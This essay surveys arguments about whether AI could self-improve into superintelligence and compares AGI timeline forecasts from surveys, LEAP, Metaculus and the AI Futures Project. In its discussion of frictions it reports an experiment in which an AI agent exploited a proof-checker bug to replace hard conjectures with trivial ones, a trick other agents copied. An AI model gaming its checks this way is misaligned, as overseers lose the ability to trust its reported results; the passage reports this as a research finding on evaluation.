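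Models trained on human writing may stall near the human level, a possibility Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. It seems very unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. The comparison is a little unfair, because people also needed centuries and a great many experiments to get there. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself, and the Navier–Stokes proof went beyond what any mathematician had published. Neither is evidence that AI can invent a concept as new as gravitation was. But an AI could be more intelligent than any human without inventing such a concept, since hardly any humans have done so.

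The argument depends mostly on the step to superintelligence, which Chalmers defends by induction. He reasons that each system is more intelligent than its designer by some fixed margin and can therefore build a successor that is better by at least the same margin, so enough generations would produce superintelligence. This requires what he calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

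He describes how it might fail. A 10% gain in intelligence might lead to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, so that even an endless line of machines would end up only about 21% more intelligent than the system they started from. Intelligence may also have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers.

The thesis doesn't have to hold forever, since a hundred generations might be enough. It also doesn't have to be about intelligence, which helps if Gopnik is right that no such single thing exists. If better programmers could build better programmers, programming ability would explode, and whatever else depends on it would increase too. That might well include scientific ability, though Chalmers is less sure about the capacity to be happy.

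### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants that AI may reach roughly human level but disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad first argues that predicting anything like this requires very good evidence, and that Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with only one example. In that example, a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that the example comes from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being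 able to design a computer, so the example is weak evidence about intelligence as such.

Another objection is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Keeping up the pace of progress in computer chips took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad argues that artificial researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves.

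Genewein and colleagues reply that artificial researchers are much easier to multiply than human ones. If the effective computing power available to AI grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many of them for the same money after about 15 months. This is a good reply, but it assumes that computing power and efficiency will keep improving at their present pace, and the objection is partly about whether they will. Whether research effort grows faster than the problems get harder has to be settled quantitatively.

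Bottlenecks limit how much AI can speed up a process. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of the work enormously and leaves the last tenth alone, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. If AI then took over nine-tenths of what remained, the limit would rise to a hundred times. So what matters most is how quickly the human share shrinks.

Thorstad also points to physical limits. Transistors are already only about ten atoms across, and chip factories cost billions of dollars. Both are serious problems for a self-improvement loop that depends on better hardware. Recent versions of the argument mostly concern software, which a company can improve without building new hardware.

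His last objection is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear growth in performance. A 2022 study by Thompson and colleagues found this in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times in fifty years, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

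In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) convincingly answers the argument about games. Players' strength in chess and Go is usually measured in Elo points, and every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. Ord notes that Elo is therefore logarithmic, so a program whose Elo rises in a straight line is improving exponentially in its odds of beating a fixed opponent. It isn't clear whether Elo or odds is the more natural scale, so the chess results can't show whether intelligence grows slowly or fast.

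Thorstad's case is strongest against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude. He concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. DeepMind's definition of ASI might not require much more than that, because enough copies of an expert-level AI would already come fairly close to meeting it.

### DeepMind's four pathways

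Genewein and colleagues describe four ways of getting from AGI to ASI, rather than relying on Good's argument alone. All four could happen at once.

Developers could keep scaling up computing power, model size and data, and performance has so far improved fairly predictably with scale. But more computing power without better methods might not take a single system very far. Brute force fails even in chess, where good programs search cleverly and examine only a tiny fraction of the possible games.

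Researchers could also find a new paradigm, such as a completely different architecture or kind of hardware, but this is close to impossible to forecast. The report separates it from improvements that many people are already working on, such as letting a model keep learning after its release.

A collective of AGIs, organised like a company or a market, might become superintelligent even if none of its members is. A human chief executive can't talk to every employee, so companies need layers of managers, but an AGI chief executive could talk to all of them. But human groups benefit from having members who know different things, and nobody knows how much a million copies of one model would gain from working together.

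The remaining pathway is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research, which yields better AI that speeds up research further. AI can write better code or design better chips for its successors, and it can leave behind proofs, tools and worked solutions for later models to learn from. AIs can also specialise, and this division of labour might free up resources, just as Einstein could work out general relativity only because he didn't need to farm all day. This is the pathway that could be explosive, but forecasters have no earlier case to base a forecast on.

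Genewein and colleagues list seven frictions for the transition as a whole. Based on their discussion, the table matches each friction with the pathways it seems to affect most.

| Friction | Pathways most affected | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Scaling | Simulations, data that AI generates, methods that need less data |
| Money, chips or energy run short | Scaling | Revenue from AI, more efficient systems |
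| Neural networks aren't enough | Scaling | A new paradigm |
| Research gets harder | New paradigms, self-improvement | More and better artificial researchers |
| AI can't form new concepts | Scaling, self-improvement | Collectives, learning from direct contact with the world |
| Nobody can test superhuman ability well | Self-improvement | AI that helps to build the tests |
| Governments or companies slow AI down on purpose | All four | Competition between countries and companies |

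A self-improvement loop needs a way to test whether its latest change was an improvement, and people can't easily provide one for work they don't understand. This problem gets less attention than the shortage of data, but it may be harder to solve. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others. A self-improvement loop that trained new models on the results of such a conference would have trained them to cheat.

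### Effective compute

Forecasters can at least extrapolate the scaling pathway from past trends. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. A new method that gets the same result with a third of the computation has the same effect as tripling the number of chips.

Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors. Computing power per dollar rises about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware about 2.5 times, and algorithmic efficiency about 3 times:

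1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round the yearly growth in effective compute down to a factor of 10. If the trends lasted for ten years, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10^10, or ten billion. For every copy of an AI that someone can run today, they could then run ten billion, which is more than the number of people on Earth.

Spending growth is the least secure of the three factors. Hardware has been getting cheaper at about this rate for six decades, and estimates of algorithmic progress are uncertain but mostly lie between 3 and 6. If spending grew 2.5 times a year, it would be about 9,500 times higher after ten years, so a company that spends $10 billion on hardware now would have to spend $95 trillion, most of what the world economy produces in a year.

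Experts don't seem to expect growth that fast. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) expected the power capacity of very large data centres to rise from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030. That is a 2.6-fold increase in six years, about what the spending factor assumes for one. AI spending can grow faster than this capacity for a while, because these data centres also do ordinary cloud computing and AI can take over a larger share of them, but it can't do so for a decade.

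If spending stopped growing, the other two factors would give 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 a year. Genewein and colleagues use 4, which would still cut the cost of a given piece of AI work about a million-fold in ten years, from $1 billion to a little under $1,000. They grant that newer models may need more computing power for each task, which would cancel some of the gain. Multiplying the factors also treats them as independent, but researchers need computing power to discover better algorithms, so algorithmic progress might slow if spending levelled off.

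Even rapid growth in effective compute might not cause an explosion in ability. If each further step in ability required ten times as much effective compute, tenfold growth every year would produce steady progress of one step a year.

### When the loop speeds up

Whether recursive self-improvement accelerates or fizzles out depends mostly on two numbers. Ord sets out the standard model, which adapts an economic theory of growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work a given computer can do with it, and let R be the total research effort. The growth rate of A is:

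c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and allows for researchers getting in each other's way. With λ = 0.6, for example, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 50%. The exponent β (beta) is above 0 and allows for ideas getting harder to find as A rises.

With human researchers, R has nothing to do with A. But suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, H. Software that is twice as efficient then supplies twice as much research effort, so R = H × A. Putting this into the formula gives:

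growth rate of A = c × (H × A)^λ × A^(−β) = (c × H^λ) × A^(λ−β)

The part in brackets is constant. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises with A, so progress accelerates. If λ is smaller than β, progress slows, even though AI does all the work and keeps getting better at it. If they are equal, growth is exponential.

Suppose that λ − β = 0.2 and the first doubling of A takes a year. Each doubling then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.149, so the next doubling takes 0.8706 times as long. The doublings last 1 year, 0.871 years, 0.758 years and so on, and the infinite series sums to 1 / (1 − 0.8706), or about 7.7 years. If λ − β is −0.2 instead, each doubling takes 1.149 times as long as the last.

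| | λ − β = 0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 6th doubling | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| 11th doubling | 3 months | 1 year | 4 years |
| First ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20.2 years |
| All doublings | 7.7 years | Never finish | Never finish |

The three cases would be hard to tell apart in the first few years, especially with noisy data, but they would complete their tenth doubling more than fourteen years apart.

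In the model, efficiency becomes infinite after 7.7 years, so the model has to break down before then, perhaps because AI gets close to some ceiling on intelligence. Ord also finds it particularly likely that the time it takes to go round the loop once, which he calls the generation time, has a minimum. Each new model has to be designed and trained before it can help with the next. If that always takes some minimum time, only a finite number of improvements fit into any period, and they can't add up to infinity. He considers it plausible that growth would speed up as AI replaced people in the loop, settle into a much faster exponential and finally level off. This could still be extremely fast by human standards. Outsiders could also monitor the generation time as a limit on growth, and he suggests that AI companies might have to report theirs.

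### Estimates, and the shortage of experiments

Researchers usually estimate the ratio of λ to β, which they call r. An r above 1 means the same as λ being greater than β. They can estimate it from history by asking how many times efficiency doubled for each doubling of research input. The economist Karthik Tadepalli collects several such estimates in Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*:

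| Estimate | Based on | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but three of the five ranges include values both above and below 1. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. It assumes that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year while research staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. The same calculation gives about 1.3 if efficiency grows 3-fold a year, as in DeepMind's arithmetic, and about 2.1 if it grows 6-fold.

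Tadepalli also objects to the simple model because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. In a more realistic model, AI must become efficient enough at the tasks it can do and must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough to keep them from becoming a bottleneck. The second condition looks easier to meet. Since 2023, the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. This assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI and that nothing else about them matters much.

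Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain numbers. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% chance of an intelligence explosion, since it only reflects the spread of published estimates. The model also leaves out the computing power that companies need for training and experiments, and either need could prevent an explosion.

Experiments are probably the more important omission. AI researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. If small experiments are good enough, more efficient software lets a company run more of them on the same chips, and the loop continues. But if useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, the company can't run more of them, however many artificial researchers it has. In the extreme case, R stops growing while β keeps making progress harder. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the values that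 give the 7.7-year explosion, each doubling would then take 32% longer than the last.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone couldn't cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether they have to. Researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, and AI might get better at this. Training also takes time, currently three months or more for some models.

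The group, which includes researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, on the whole takes an intelligence explosion seriously. If r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. The second condition is a large assumption, and the shortage of experiments is the best reason to doubt it.

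### The loop so far

AI already does a good deal of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. This share doesn't measure how much faster research became. If it refers to working time and the other 74% of the work took as long as before, the greatest possible speedup would be 1.35 times. The increase matters more than the level, because each additional percentage point of the work that AI takes over raises this limit by more than the one before.

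Chan and colleagues also describe progress on single tasks. In 2023 AI could complete only research tasks that take a person seconds, and the best systems now complete some that take experts hours or days. One automated system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. By some tentative extrapolations, AI will be able to do months-long projects by mid-2028. These results are good evidence that AI can do useful research work, but AI that succeeds on tests doesn't always speed up real work. GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can solve in hours or days.

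If experiments are scarce, it matters whether AI can choose good ones. Chan and colleagues cite studies showing that, in some situations, AI already predicts more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. Wasting fewer experiments partly makes up for not being able to run more. But a single improvement gives the feedback loop only a one-time boost. For the loop to keep accelerating, the AI's choices would have to keep improving, and eventually few wasted experiments will be left to eliminate.

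The other half of the loop is the effect of better software on what AI can do. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in the length of task that AI can complete, and that growth in computing power accounts for the rest. An explosion driven by software would require software to have a large effect, and on this estimate it does. But the explosion would have to happen without the growth in computing power that accounts for the other 54%.

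The evidence that AI speeds up AI research is much stronger than the evidence that the speedup sustains itself. Chan and colleagues think the gains haven't yet reached the level that would start an explosion, though they are probably getting close. The most useful missing numbers, which companies have but mostly don't publish, are how they divide their computing power between experiments and artificial researchers and how much progress they get from each.

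### What experts have said about the gap

In a poll conducted in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence existed, meaning AI that can do most professions as well as a typical human. Respondents then gave the probability that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years of its arrival. The median answers were 10% and 75%. Among respondents from a list of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, the medians were 5% and 50%.

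Most respondents expected a takeoff of years or decades, and few expected it to finish within two years. These answers are now mainly of historical interest, because the respondents had never seen a modern language model and nobody could yet measure how much AI contributed to AI research.

AI Impacts put a similar question to AI researchers in 2022, in the survey before the one Grace and colleagues reported. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of HLMI. This result isn't directly comparable with the earlier poll's, because the 2022 survey set a higher bar for both HLMI and what came after it. AI Impacts also described the feedback argument, in which automated research makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and asked how likely it was to be broadly right. The median answer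 was about an even chance.

LEAP's fourth wave, from November and December 2025, covered AI research but had no question about the length of the gap between general AI and superintelligence, so its answers give only some indirect evidence of what the panel expected. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected the value of top AI companies per employee to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030 and to $32 million by the end of 2040. Experts who were confident of an intelligence explosion in the 2030s would presumably have given much higher numbers, and a minority may have done so without it showing in the median.

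The panel's short-term record is a reason not to rely too heavily on these forecasts. The median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though the median expert had expected this to take five years. The test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers.

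## Why long-term forecasts use the transition, and how definitions move the dates

Forecasts made in 2026 put human-level AI anywhere from 2027 to the second half of the century. Some of this spread is real disagreement about AI, but much of it comes from forecasters predicting different events.

### What the transition does in a forecast

A forecaster looking thirty years ahead needs a target that won't go out of date, and AGI is a convenient one. Almost all the questions in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) repeated those of 2016 and 2022. Human-level AI was still worth asking about in 2023, when a question about the translation software of 2016 would have been useless. Repeating the question revealed a large change of opinion. Sarma and colleagues report that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers saw an even chance of high-level machine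 intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2060 to 2047.

Past trends may also stop being a guide after the transition. An economist who expects the world economy to grow by 3% a year from 2026 would forecast that it will be 2.7 times as large by 2060. That forecast would be much too low if AGI arrived in 2047 and raised growth to 30% a year, the tenfold acceleration that forecasters often use as a test of transformative AI.

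| Assumption | World economy in 2060 (2026 = 1) |
|---|---|
| No transition, 3% growth throughout | 2.7 |
| Growth rises to 30% in 2050 | 28 |
| Growth rises to 30% in 2047 | 56 |

Growth wouldn't jump to 30% overnight, and it might never get there, since companies need time to build power stations and reorganise their work. But even a much smaller and slower rise would leave the forecasts far apart. Delaying the date by only three years also halves the result.

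An economist who can't decide between the first and last rows would do better to plan for each outcome separately than to average them. If each has a 50% chance, the average is an economy about 30 times as large, which is far from either outcome. The transition is a natural place to divide the two cases.

Forecasters can then ask conditional questions about a branch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which people estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as far in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. On the assumption that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects, the estimate rose to 18%, which must be the superforecasters' figure because the experts had started at 20%.

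These two answers also limit the probability a person can consistently give the month-long milestone. Someone who gives very fast progress an 8% chance overall, and an 18% chance if AI passes the milestone, can't put the chance of passing it above 8/18, or about 44%. A planner who shared those views and then learned that AI had passed the milestone should raise their estimate of very fast progress from 8% to 18%, but should still think it unlikely.

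Sarma and colleagues recommend asking more conditional questions about policy, such as how the dates would move under different investments or diplomatic agreements. A minister can't tell from a 20% forecast of some event whether a particular decision would change that probability. AI could eventually make such conditional questions easy to answer. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is still unknown whether they are as good at conditional questions.

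Finally, steps along the transition can serve as triggers for revising plans that assume a long wait. Sarma and colleagues propose two: AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. By August 2026, AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision, so by that measure one company was about halfway to the second trigger.

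A trigger of this kind works even if people disagree about whether AGI has arrived. That is a considerable advantage because, in RAND's 2024 war games, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

Organising a forecast around the transition may lead planners to neglect futures where it doesn't happen. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and progress continue. They accept that a technical plateau, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation could bring a long slump, in which AGI dates would matter much less than the ordinary economics of innovation. But they don't develop that scenario in detail.

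### Dates from surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and summarized the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The median respondent expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. OpenAI's system did so less than two years after the survey.

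The 2023 round of Grace and colleagues' survey, which had 2,778 respondents, shows how much a definition can matter. Assuming that science continued without disruption, respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. They gave the full automation of labour (FAOL) the same chances by 2037 and 2116.

The 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 is hard to explain as a prediction about technology, because the two milestones are nearly the same event. Sarma and colleagues write in their summary that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a long delay. But respondents were asked when machines *could* do every occupation, not when employers would use them. The two sets of answers are not very consistent, and readers can't see this when a forecast quotes only one of them.

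The wording of a question can change the forecast dates even when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts asked some people for the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached, and asked others how likely it was within fixed numbers of years. A consistent person would describe the same probability curve either way. According to Sarma and colleagues, framing effects within a single definition can shift the estimates by 10 to 15 years. In the growth calculation above, delaying the transition from 2047 to 2057 would make the economy of 2060 about a tenth as large.

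The forecast date also depends on how analysts process the answers after the survey closes. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgment. Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 90%, 40% and 20%. An analyst who averages the curves will report a 50% chance by 2047, while one who takes the median will report 40% for that year and so a later date for the 50% chance.

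Comparing surveys across decades is harder still. Müller and Bostrom found median estimates of a 50% chance of HLMI by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The later survey's date of 2047 falls within the first range, but its definition of HLMI is much harder to meet. If respondents took the definitions seriously, expert opinion moved a long way towards earlier arrival in the ten years between the surveys. The two surveys also questioned different groups of people, so this comparison can only be rough.

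### LEAP's question about AGI

LEAP's eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains, the panel had to consider a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform a 90th-percentile human professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The comparison is with how well people performed in 2025.
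- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the LEAP panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median chance of 80%, with a median date of 2047.

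It would be a mistake to report this as "experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050". The dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, so they have to be multiplied by the 80%. That gives a chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The date of an even chance would then be around 2057. (This is approximate, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to another.)

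The definition is strict about occupations but lenient about task failures and cost. It covers *every* non-physical occupation, so an AI that beat nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers but couldn't do an air traffic controller's job wouldn't qualify. However, the AI may fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, and it could cost $200 an hour where a human worker costs $40. The human standard is fixed at 2025, so it doesn't rise as workers get better tools.

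The question also depends on the panel's agreement, not only on AGI's existence. Someone might expect a qualifying system in 2040 but think the panel would argue about it until 2045. The advantage is that the institute can settle the question by asking the panel.

A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's post gives another definition, under which AGI arrives when an AI product can beat the best humans at nearly all non-physical work. This requires more skill, because the AI must beat the best human and not just nine professionals in ten. But it has no cost limit and doesn't require success in every occupation. A reader who used the footnote's definition would apply the date 2050 to a different event.

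LEAP's AGI is easier to achieve than Grace and colleagues' HLMI in most ways, since it leaves out physical work, allows some failures and permits a much higher cost. Surprisingly, LEAP's experts, answering in 2026, still gave a later date than the AI researchers did in 2023. The requirement that the panel agree may account for a few years of the difference. A more likely reason is that LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, and people outside AI research may well expect slower progress.

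### Metaculus, compute models and the AI Futures Project

In early 2026, the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, was about 2033. In 2020 it was about 2070. Sarma and colleagues point out that a prediction platform needs results it can check, so it must turn AGI into a list of specific achievements. Such a list is usually easier to satisfy than the broad idea, which makes the forecast date earlier. Metaculus has both "weak" and "strong" versions of AGI. Some of its criteria include robotics, and the dates for those also moved much closer.

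In real-money markets, a bet on 2045 also ties up money for about two decades, so few people make one, and a rich participant can move the price fairly easily.

Forecasts from models based on computing power have also moved earlier. Cotra's brain-based report of 2020 put the median date at around 2050. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than she had assumed. Sarma and colleagues cite analyses with newer data that put the central date around 2030.

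The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting team, expects a much faster transition. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows progress by much. It describes this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, described in this update as AI that can automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028.

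Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the median date for the superhuman researcher before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. The team converted this to a 1.7-fold speedup from AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of the team's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

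The team checked the forecast by extrapolating three trends. The recent improvement in AI's research taste gives July or September 2027, depending on how the calculation treats uncertainty. The share of Anthropic's work that AI automates gives late 2027, and employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them give mid-2028.

These results are close together, but they aren't very independent. Most extrapolate from recent progress at the leading companies, particularly Anthropic. METR wouldn't have been surprised if Anthropic's total speedup were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At 1.3, with 80% of the acceleration due to AI, the AI-driven speedup would be only about 1.2, which the team used as an estimate for May 2026. In that case, there might have been no recent acceleration to extrapolate.

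Earlier updates from the team show how a forecast can move when the forecaster changes their mind about what a milestone requires. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of faster progress. He had also previously thought that an automated coder would need to complete three-year software tasks with 80% success, and now thought one-year tasks would be enough. If task length doubles every four months, as he estimated, it takes a little over six months to triple, so this change alone brought the date forward by about half a year.

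*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) acknowledged that nobody knew what length of task corresponded to an automated coder, or whether any finite length did. It added two ways of estimating the threshold, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

The table compares the main dates. Each is the date by which the group gave an even chance, unless the table says otherwise.

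| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | HLMI: most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040–2050 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | FAOL: every occupation | 2116 |
| Metaculus | Early 2026 | AGI, by the platform's own criteria | About 2033 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, by LEAP's definition | 2050, if before 2100 |
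| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, by LEAP's definition | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

### Disagreement that remains when definitions match

Some of these forecasts differ because they are about different milestones. A forecast of 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher doesn't contradict a forecast of 2050 for an AI that can do every office job, because the researcher needn't be able to do anyone else's work. A milestone is also much easier to reach if it excludes physical work. In a survey of predictions for 2025, forecasters gave a median of 2030 for "HLMI". The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that the term there meant AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task. This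 is a third meaning of HLMI, and its date is 17 years earlier than Grace and colleagues'.

But matching the definitions can also widen the gap between two forecasts. TED-AI is in most respects harder to reach than LEAP's AGI, because it has to match the top experts, while LEAP's AGI only has to beat nine in ten professionals. Yet Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI at least a 35% chance before 2028, while the LEAP experts' answers imply only about a 20% chance of their AGI by 2039. The LEAP experts answered six months earlier, before some impressive results, and their question required a commercial product and the panel's agreement. These differences probably explain part of the gap, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

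Sarma and colleagues draw the same distinction. They find that different definitions cause much of the apparent disagreement, but that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still often reach very different conclusions. When an earlier LEAP question asked about AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, for example, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance and another quarter gave 30% or less. The problems are clearly defined, so a vague definition can't explain that gap.

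Sarma and colleagues group the remaining disputes under three questions: whether current methods can reach general ability, how quickly society will adopt AI, and how quickly AI will improve once it contributes to its own development. People who agree on one question can easily disagree on another, and even people who use the same model can disagree. In a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, the result depends mostly on how fast AI replaces human researchers, so assuming different speeds gives either a gradual transition or a very abrupt one.

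More discussion may do little to reduce disagreement about AI risk. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and specialists held months of structured debate on the subject and still disagreed substantially. One might hope to settle the dispute by checking whose predictions have come true, since some participants have good records on short-term questions.

### What the track record implies

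Todd compared a range of forecasts with 18 months of progress and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, as events they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. The table lists the clearest cases.

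| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Software task length at 80% success | Most forecasters: about 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Over 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
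| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, annualised | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The task-length forecast was out of date before the survey closed. LEAP's experts and superforecasters predicted 3.4 and 3.5 hours by the end of the year, and on May 8, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. (That is far longer than Huxiu's 70 minutes for the newer GPT-6 Astra, so the two figures probably come from different sets of tasks.)

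The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. Todd, more optimistic than most, had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering difficult test questions and having new ideas. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

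Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one, but the faster trend continued. He also misjudged how test scores rise. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, doubling a score from 2% to 4% is as large a step as doubling it from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and expects another two percentage points will guess far too low.

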